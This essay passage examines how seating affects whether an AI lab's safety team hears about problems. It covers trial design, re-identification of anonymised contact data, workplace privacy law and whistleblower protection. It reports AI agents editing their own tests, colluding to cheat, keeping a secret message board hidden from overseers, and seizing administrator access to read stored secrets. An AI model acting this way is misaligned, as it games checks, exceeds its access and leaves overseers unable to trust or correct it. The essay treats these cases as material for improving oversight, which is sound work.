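Suppose that three researchers know about the edited tests and the safety team has ten members, so 30 pairs of people could pass on the news. Suppose also that each pair has a 5% chance of talking about work in a given week, and that the edited tests come up in one in ten of those conversations. Each pair then has a 0.5% chance of passing on the news that week, and the chance that at least one pair does is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. If the teams move apart and each pair's chance of talking about work falls to 1%, the chance that the safety team hears the news that week falls to 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%.

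If there is also a formal report that gets through half the time, the safety team misses the news only when the report and all the conversations fail. Its chance of hearing the news is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.995³⁰, or about 57%, when the teams sit close together, and about 51% when they sit apart.

| Chance that the formal report gets through | Teams close | Teams apart | Cost of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
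| No formal report | 14.0% | 3.0% | 11.0 points |
| 50% | 57.0% | 51.5% | 5.5 points |
| 90% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 1.1 points |

Distance matters most where formal channels are weak. A lab's average reporting performance is a poor guide to where that is, because a reporting system might catch nine in ten of the incidents its designers anticipated but hardly any of the oddities they didn't. Seating would make almost no difference to whether the safety team hears about the anticipated incidents, but it could decide whether the team has much chance of hearing about the oddities.

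The table covers a single week, and how much waiting helps depends on whether the same pairs talk each week. If every pair has a fresh chance each week, the safety team hears the news through conversation alone within four weeks 45% of the time when the teams are close and 11% when they are apart. But perhaps the same pairs talk every week, 5% of them when the teams are close and 1% when they are apart, and the others never do. The chance that none of the 30 pairs talks is then 21% when the teams are close and 74% when they are apart (0.99³⁰). If no pair talks, the safety team might still not have heard the news after a year.

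All these inputs are invented. The calculation also assumes that pairs talk independently of each other, and that the formal report succeeds or fails independently of the conversations. Neither is quite right. Three researchers on one project face the same deadline, so they may all stop chatting in the same week. Someone who considers the edited tests trivial may neither report them nor mention them, which would make conversation a poorer backup than the table shows. It would be a better backup if people who don't bother to fill in a form still complain about the problem in conversation.

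### When only a log records the problem

The calculation starts with three people who have noticed something. That may be too many in a lab where AI agents do most of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive sessions worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). If strange results were equally likely in any hour of work, agents there would be the first to encounter 95% of them.

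People also step in less often than they used to. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that Anthropic's coding agent took without human help in a session rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while human contributions per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

If only one researcher notices the edited tests, the chance that the safety team hears about them in conversation within a week falls to about 5% when the teams sit close together and 1% when they sit apart. The chance is zero with either seating arrangement if nobody notices, as may have happened with the cheating that OpenAI later found in its training records.

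Distance can still matter even though anyone with access can open the agents' logs from anywhere, because the logs can be too long to read in full. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) cites the workforce study's estimate of how long people would need to read everything their agents write. At 250 words a minute, a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 424 in engineering and research. Ten safety testers reading for 40 hours each would not finish a week's output from one typical researcher's agents.

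Somebody therefore has to decide which parts of the logs to read, and a passing remark can be a good guide. A tester who hears that a model did something odd to its test files on Tuesday may need only ten minutes to check the log. Without the remark, the tester might never open it. Written records can replace some conversation, but they can also make a brief conversation more useful, because the tester no longer needs the researcher to remember every detail.

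Other agents can do some of the reading. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's staff now build tools to monitor their agents' work, and that the share of interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. A safety team could have an agent search every training log for signs that a model had tampered with its tests. Unlike a standing question to researchers, this wouldn't rely on a busy person to decide what is worth mentioning. But the safety team would still have to describe what it was looking for, and the agent would have to recognise cases that didn't quite fit that description.

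An agent might also pass information between teams that never meet. Montti (2026), in *Anthropic's @Claude Enters Workplace As A Slack Channel Coworker*, describes a version of Claude that joins Slack channels, remembers the conversations there and takes on tasks. If it could read the research team's channel and post in the safety team's, the researcher's two-line note might reach the right tester in minutes. This could help teams separated only by distance, but a lab that keeps safety staff out of a project would presumably keep their agents out too.

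Agents are also bad at signalling what is urgent. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared them to children who want a juice box opened and sound as alarmed as a child with a bleeding finger. A safety team that receives a hundred alerts a day that all sound urgent could easily miss the important one. More seriously, the agents in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had secretly helped each other cheat, so one agent's report on another may leave out what the safety team needs. A researcher who saw the run provides a separate check.

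Safety staff who send agents to ask their questions may get less help than if they asked directly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that many people at the company connect ChatGPT to Slack, but that people really dislike it when a co-worker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the co-worker asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression, but if he is right, a tester who already knows the researcher has an advantage that an agent can't supply.

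### Understanding the news in time to use it

When information reaches a safety team at an AI lab, the team is better placed to understand it than many safety specialists in other industries. The inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, for example, saw rust and didn't know what it meant. Many AI safety researchers have trained models themselves and would recognise from even a short message that a model was cheating on its tests.

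The researcher may have less to tell the tester, however. One engineer in Anthropic's 2025 interviews said that people fixing a hard problem by hand read a lot of documents and code that turned out not to matter, but learned how the whole system worked by doing so. The engineer said they learn less this way now because Claude takes them straight to the problem. A researcher whose agent found and closed the hole in the tests may know only that a run failed and now works, so the tester might learn more from the log than from an hour with the researcher.

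Another Anthropic employee had the opposite experience. They knew so much about how their team's code worked that explaining it to Claude often took longer than doing the job themselves. When knowledge like this exists only in people's heads, a tester has to talk to those people, and sitting nearby would probably make that easier. Since August 2025, labs have put far more of their work through agents, which need written instructions, so people may have written down more of what they know, and what is still unwritten is likely to be what nobody has thought to explain.

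Delays in hearing about problems matter more when projects are short. OpenAI built its coding agent Codex in seven weeks, according to TechSpot. If a safety team hears about a problem by chance three weeks after it happens, 43% of a seven-week project has gone by, but only 6% of a year-long one. A delay that would hardly matter in the product development Allen studied could leave an AI safety team with no time to rewrite a test. Researchers in a hurry also have less time to explain things. One employee in Anthropic's 2026 study described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible, and the Manchester call handlers helped their neighbours less when they were busy.

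The last link, from understanding to action, has the least evidence. Brown and colleagues cite research at a bank in Prague in which teams that talked informally with people outside their own group performed better. Team performance at a bank is very different from a decision to stop a launch, which may depend less on what the safety team knows than on whether anyone has to listen to it. The studies of bank supervision are more relevant, because banks took more risks after their local supervisors left, but those supervisors had legal powers that a lab's safety team lacks. If executives have already settled on a launch date, hearing about the edited tests three weeks sooner may give the safety team more time to object without changing the decision.

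## Measuring contact inside an AI lab, and the limits privacy sets

The calculations about the edited tests used invented inputs because no lab has published real ones. A lab could measure many of these inputs among its own staff, and an office move it was already planning would be a good opportunity. It would be difficult to do this without creating a record of who talks to whom that managers or thieves could misuse.

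### Moving teams in stages

Suppose a lab has 12 safety groups, each testing one research team's models, and wants to seat every group beside its research team. It could run a stepped-wedge trial by leaving everyone in place for three months, then moving three groups each quarter in random order.

The groups still waiting to move show roughly what would have happened without a move. If contact rises by 30% in the groups that have moved and by 20% in those still waiting, perhaps because a launch is keeping everyone busy, the move accounts for a rise of about 8% (1.3 divided by 1.2). A before-and-after comparison would have attributed the full 30% to the move. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Bernstein and Turban had a comparison group of this kind.

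The order in which groups move should be random because managers might otherwise start with the groups that already work most closely with researchers. The lab should keep each group's managers, clearances and regular meetings the same throughout the trial. If a group gets new desks and access to a secret project on the same day, nobody can tell which one helped.

News will sometimes spread from one safety group to another. A tester who has moved may mention an odd training run to a colleague whose group has yet to move, which makes the effects of the two seating arrangements look more alike than they are. Recording which group heard first, and from whom, would show how often this happens.

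A trial of moving teams together may reveal little about the effects of moving them apart. In Catalini's Paris study, laboratories that became neighbours started new joint work, but separation had no clear effect on existing partnerships. A lab is unlikely to separate teams on purpose to see whether safety suffers, but it could take the same measurements whenever an expiring lease or a full floor forces a team to move out.

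### How long the news takes

The main outcome should be the time between someone at the lab first seeing a problem and the safety team learning of it. Reviewers could work this out from chat messages, bug reports and changes to code. They would look for the first sign that anyone had noticed the problem and the first sign that someone on the safety team knew enough to ask about it or change a test.

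OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows why the start and end of this period need to be defined carefully. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first note on what became the secret message board on 12 May, about two weeks before an internal team saw activity there. The period starts when the team saw that activity.

When the period ends depends on whose knowledge counts. On-call staff knew about the board roughly a month after the first sighting, but the leaders of the July response still didn't know after more than five weeks. OpenAI hasn't published when its safety staff learned of the board, so outsiders can't calculate the delay that this study would measure.

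Measuring only how long news takes to reach the safety team would give the wrong answer, because some news never arrives. Suppose that when the teams sit together, the safety team hears about eight of ten problems, after an average of six days. When they sit apart, it hears about four of ten, after an average of three days. Separation has tripled the number of problems that the safety team never hears about, from two in ten to six, yet the average delay has halved because it covers only the problems the team heard about. Reviewers should therefore compare the seating arrangements by the share of all problems that the safety team knew about after, say, seven days and 28 days.

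The search for problems has to begin in the research teams' records, because the safety team's files would show only the problems that team had heard about. Labs can already search old records on a large scale. When Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had got into outside systems, it reviewed more than 141,000 items from its cybersecurity testing, according to Axios. The people who date each event should not know where the teams were sitting at the time, since that knowledge might lead them to settle doubtful cases in favour of the result they expect.

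### Why a dozen teams may be too few

Suppose a safety team hears about 60% of problems within a week when it sits close to the researchers and 40% when it sits apart. With 40 problems under each arrangement, the 95% interval for the benefit of sitting close would run from about −1 to 41 percentage points, so the lab couldn't rule out that seating made no difference. It would need about 95 problems under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

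Even that number is enough only if the problems are independent, and problems within one group depend on the same few people. If one tester has a good friend on the research team, that group may hear about nearly everything wherever it sits. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems per group and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. With ten problems per group and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the lab needs about 180 problems under each arrangement.

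Each additional problem traced in the same groups adds less information. At that correlation, 12 groups can never provide as much information as 120 independent problems, however many problems the reviewers trace in them. Comparing each group with its own past avoids much of this limit, because the tester's friend is there both before and after the move. This is another advantage of moving groups in stages.

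A lab is unlikely to have hundreds of serious incidents to study, but it will have plenty of minor oddities. Each month, a reviewer could pick five at random from each research team's bug reports and, four weeks after each report, ask someone in the matching safety group whether they had heard of it. That would give 60 answers a month across the 12 groups. Including a few invented oddities would show how often people claim to know about things that never happened. Asking about an oddity also tells people about it, so the reviewer can use each one only once.

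This method misses anything that nobody wrote down. It also assumes that news of minor oddities travels much like news of serious ones, which may not be true if people take more trouble to report the serious ones.

### What contact data would add

Contact is more frequent than incidents, so a trial could detect a change in it within weeks. But if contact were the main outcome, a lab could report success because free lunches had brought the teams together, even if nobody discussed work there. Contact can also rise because two teams are arguing about a launch.

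Contact data are more useful for explaining the main result. If contact doubles but news reaches the safety team no sooner, access restrictions, poor understanding or lack of time may be holding it up. If news arrives sooner without more contact, one well-placed engineer may be passing on most of it.

Elmer and colleagues found that RFID badges miss much face-to-face contact. Message records already exist, and a lab can count messages between two teams without reading them. But if a safety group moves next to the researchers and starts talking to them instead of writing, the count will fall even though the teams communicate more. A lab that used only badges or only message records could mistake a switch between talking and writing for a change in how much the teams communicate.

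### How a map without names identifies people

Researchers usually replace names with codes before they share contact data, but a person's pattern of contacts can still identify them. Suppose a lab circulates the following map of a six-person safety team.

| Code | Talks to | Number of contacts | Links among those contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | P2, P3, P4, P5 | 4 | 2 |
| P2 | P1, P3, P4 | 3 | 2 |
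| P3 | P1, P2 | 2 | 1 |
| P4 | P1, P2, P6 | 3 | 1 |
| P5 | P1 | 1 | 0 |
| P6 | P4 | 1 | 0 |

A manager who knows that Dana talks to three colleagues, only two of whom talk to each other, can work out that Dana is P4. Four of the six people can be identified this way, because nobody else has both the same number of contacts and the same number of links between those contacts. P5 and P6 match on both numbers, but a manager who knows which quiet tester talks to Dana can tell them apart. If the map also covered the rest of the company, the manager could then see every researcher, lawyer or executive whom Dana had met.

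*Privacy and Uniqueness of Neighborhoods in Social Networks* (2020) describes this kind of attack and points out that the links can be private information even when nothing else is attached to them. *The effect of distant connections on node anonymity in complex networks* (2023) measured how much the second step, which separates P5 from P6, helps an attacker. In 19 of 36 real networks, the share of identifiable people more than doubled when the attacker knew about one link to a person who already stood out. In one of them, the share rose from 33% to 83%.

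Researchers have known for years that removing names from a network map doesn't always hide who is in it. In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) studied people with accounts on both Twitter and the photo-sharing site Flickr. Using only the pattern of links, they identified a third of these people in an anonymized map of Twitter, with an error rate of 12%.

Later research used data much closer to what badges collect. In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to turn a week of someone's contacts into a list of numbers, so that weeks from the same person gave similar lists and weeks from different people gave dissimilar ones. An attacker who has one week of data labeled with the target's name can then search the data without names for the closest match.

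The researchers tested the method on Bluetooth records from 587 university students. The closest match was the right person 26% of the time, about 150 times as often as a random guess. The right person was among the ten closest matches 60% of the time. In phone records from 43,606 people, the method identified 15% from their direct contacts alone and 52% when it also used their contacts' contacts. It still identified 24% when the two sets of records were 20 weeks apart.

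A lab therefore can't make old contact records safe by giving everyone a new code each week. In the phone study, people with more interactions were also easier to identify, so a lab's gatekeepers may be among the most exposed. Matches became less accurate in weeks with a public holiday, when people broke their routines. An office move might briefly have a similar effect, until people settled into new routines.

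*Modelling Memory for Individual Re-identification in Decentralised Mobile Contact Tracing Applications* (2020) examined a simpler risk, that someone might remember who they were with. People were easier to identify if they often met the person who remembered them, partly because some of those meetings took place when few others were around. If a record shows two badges together at nine in the evening, when only two people were on the floor, either of them can name both badge holders.

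More recent work is somewhat reassuring. De Jong, van der Loo and Takes (2026) argue in *Fuzzy k-anonymity in complex networks* that real snoopers rarely know someone's contacts exactly. They treated two people as indistinguishable if their numbers of contacts, and of links among those contacts, differed by no more than 5%. Across 39 networks, an average of 64% of the people who stood out under exact knowledge no longer did under this looser test.

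The reassurance is weaker for people with few contacts. People in the French office that Génois and colleagues studied had about 15 contacts on average. 5% of 15 is less than one, so two people with about that many contacts look alike only if they have exactly the same number. The number of links among their contacts may differ, but only if there are at least 20 links. At 10%, the numbers of contacts may differ by one.

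De Jong and colleagues also tried deleting up to 5% of the links. In the 12 networks they tested, their best method, combined with 5% uncertainty, left more than 90% of people indistinguishable from someone else. But the deletions noticeably changed which people appeared most central. For a lab, this would damage the data that shows who connects safety with research.

### Can staff freely say no?

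Brown and colleagues sought consent about as carefully as anyone in this field. The University of Cambridge's ethics committee approved their study of the office move, and the company's lawyer and privacy manager checked the forms. The researchers invited everyone in three research groups, then met each potential participant in person to discuss the details. Participants could leave at any time or have any of their data deleted, and the researchers promised to anonymise whatever they published. Forty people joined, three declined, and nobody asked for data to be removed.

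The low refusal rate may mean that people trusted the university, or that some found it hard to refuse once their whole group had been invited. The researchers didn't have to make anyone wear a badge, because seeing colleagues with theirs reminded those who had forgotten. But visible badges also reveal who has refused. An AI lab could give dummy badges to people who decline, so that neither their colleagues nor their managers would know.

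Consent to wear a badge is more doubtful when an employer asks for it than when a university does. A manager who asks staff to wear badges also decides their pay and promotion, and may see refusal as a lack of commitment. A safety tester who has just objected to a launch has particular reason not to seem difficult. An employer can promise that refusing will have no consequences, but staff can't easily check whether it keeps the promise.

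*Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (2014) warns that someone's deleted data may be recoverable from other users' records. If a tester withdraws and the lab deletes only the records from the tester's own badge, the researchers' badges may still have recorded every meeting with the tester. The lab has to delete both badges' records of each contact, along with anything it inferred from them. In the study by Brown and colleagues, this would include contacts they had assumed between two people because both were near a third.

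### What the law requires

A lab with staff in San Francisco, London and Dublin would have to follow several sets of rules. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, but Creţu and colleagues explain that EU regulators have treated data as anonymous only if it resists attempts to single a person out, link two records about the same person, or infer facts about someone. Contact records without names would probably fail the linking test.

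In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board that coded data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, because that depends on whether the recipient could reasonably identify anyone. The GDPR might therefore not apply to coded badge data held by a university without the key, but the lab that handed out the badges would find it hard to argue that its own use of the data was outside the GDPR.

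Consent counts under the GDPR only if people give it freely. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers this unlikely for most monitoring at work, because employees depend on their employer. A lab would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" instead. It would need to show that it had a good reason for the study, that no less intrusive method would do, and that the interests of its staff did not outweigh its own. A badge study would have trouble meeting the second condition if the lab could answer its question by tracing incidents.

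In October 2020, Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million over notes that managers at its Nuremberg service centre had kept on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The managers had picked up some of this information in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes, and the practice came to light in 2019 after an error made them visible across the company for several hours. Badge data would hold much less detail, but the case shows how information from corridor talk can end up in personnel decisions.

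The EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer employees' emotions from biometric data since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover badges that record only which other badges are nearby, but it probably covers badges that analyse voices to detect stress or anger in meetings between the two teams. The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly in its guidelines, so a lab couldn't expect to qualify just because its study concerned AI safety.

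In guidance on monitoring workers published in October 2023, the UK Information Commissioner's Office advises employers that consent is usually unsuitable because of the imbalance of power. It also advises them to tell workers what they collect and why, choose the least intrusive method, and assess the risks before starting any monitoring that could seriously affect people. In February 2024 the regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The company hadn't offered staff a clear alternative or shown why it couldn't use a less intrusive method, such as ID cards.

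California is less strict about consent. The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees of larger companies since January 2023. Employees must receive notice of what their employer collects and can ask to see, correct or delete it, with some exceptions. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 require companies to assess the risks before using automated systems to infer an employee's performance, behaviour or movements from systematic observation, which explicitly includes Bluetooth tracking and RFID. Adding microphones would create a further problem, because California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to recording.

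US federal labour law protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors, when they act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Employers may not spy on such activity or give the impression that they are doing so. In 2022 the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board proposed treating much intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively unlawful. An acting successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025, but the ban on spying still applies. A badge system that happened to record employees meeting to discuss their workload could cause legal trouble for a lab, though the law is less certain to protect a meeting about a model's dangers.

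### Staff who raise concerns

Contact records are unusually risky in an AI lab because the people with the most reason to talk to both teams may also be those who raise concerns. Suppose someone tells a regulator that a lab ignored a failed safety test. The lab has no right to search for that person, but a manager with access to badge data could quickly list the testers who had spent time with the researcher who ran the test. The list might also include colleagues who had only talked to the researcher about unrelated things.

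Who tells what to whom has become a sensitive question, as a dispute at OpenAI shows. By 1 October 2026 the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An OpenAI spokesperson said in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* that an investigation had confirmed the three mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

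The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports both sides. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

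OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave no further details about what the researchers had shared. The public accounts don't establish who is right, and neither side has suggested that badges or records of staff contact were involved.

The researchers also feared that the way people had talked about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, this would be a bad time to start a contact study at OpenAI, because worried staff might refuse to take part or avoid colleagues known for raising concerns. Some of this change would also appear in the groups waiting to move, but the trial would still measure behaviour in an unusual period.

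Whistleblower laws offer only partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most powerful models if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

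The Act covers staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who complains over lunch about edited tests may not belong to that group, and the complaint isn't a report of a catastrophic risk. Talking to an outside evaluator such as METR isn't clearly covered, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

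These laws work best when someone makes a formal report and the employer then visibly punishes them. They do less for a tester whose manager notices a suspicious pattern in the badge data and gives them duller work six months later, perhaps without the tester ever finding out why.

Companies' own policies could fill some of the gap. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Schatz's office noted that the company's code of conduct requires suppliers to forbid retaliation and provide whistleblower channels. The office asked whether OpenAI did the same, and to whom its own channels reported. A lab would need good answers to both questions before it gave staff badges to study contact between them.

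### Secrets in the pattern of meetings

Contact records could also expose a lab's plans. If eight specialists from different teams suddenly began spending four hours a day together, someone who stole the records could guess that a new project had started, and might work out what it was from the specialists' fields. The thief could also use the records to identify the gatekeepers, whose accounts would be especially useful to a spy.

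Storing the data on the lab's own computers may not keep it safe, even from the lab's models. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios. These included credentials from OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

### Choosing safeguards

Each of the main safeguards deals with a different part of the problem.

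| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside custody | Managers searching the raw records | Theft from the custodian, or a court order |
| Group totals only | Looking up one person | Small or overlapping groups can still expose someone |
| Short retention | Later searches and thefts | Nobody can recheck the results |
| Right to refuse | Forcing people to take part | Others may notice who refused |
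| Incident tracing without sensors | A map of everyday contact | Reviewers see some messages and miss unrecorded talk |

A university could hold the data, as researchers from outside the company did in Brown and colleagues' study. The lab would agree never to ask for individual records, and the university would answer only questions that both had approved in advance. The agreement should also specify what staff may tell the university's researchers. Otherwise a participant who described a training run to them could later be accused of mishandling sensitive information.

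Group totals can reveal one person's contacts when the groups overlap. Suppose the university reports that a ten-person safety team had 46 contacts with researchers last week, and a second table shows 31 contacts for the nine members who work on language models. Anyone can subtract to find that the tenth member had 15. The university should set a minimum group size and refuse to publish totals that overlap in this way. Adding a little random noise to each total would make subtraction less reliable, but it doesn't take much noise to make a small team's results useless.

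*WELD* (2025), a public dataset on emotions in a small workplace, shows how much detail researchers may have to remove to protect privacy. The release leaves out names, images, departments and seat numbers, and each record is indistinguishable from at least seven others. A simulated attempt to identify people did no better than chance. But researchers studying seating need to know who sits where and which team they belong to, so they would have to analyse those details in private and release only the results.

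Deleting badge records quickly would do little harm to the trial. The university could turn each week's records into totals for each pair of teams, check the totals, and delete the originals within days. The totals would be enough to compare groups before and after a move. The lab would be unable to identify its gatekeepers later, but staff might prefer that.

Incident tracing avoids most of these problems because it doesn't record everyday contact. But reviewers still have to read some messages about each incident, and they will learn who saw it and didn't pass the information on. If managers punish those people, staff will write less down and the next review will find less. Reviewers should therefore report roles and dates without names, and let people describe their own part before anyone searches their messages.

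A lab could begin with tracing and the monthly questions about minor oddities, since these measure what the safety team learns. Weekly counts of messages between teams would add some information about contact at little extra risk, provided nobody could break them down by person. Badges would be worth considering only if news began to reach the safety team sooner once the moves had taken place, and the lab had a practical reason to know whether face-to-face conversation was the cause, such as deciding whether to pay for more space on the research floor or schedule another weekly call.
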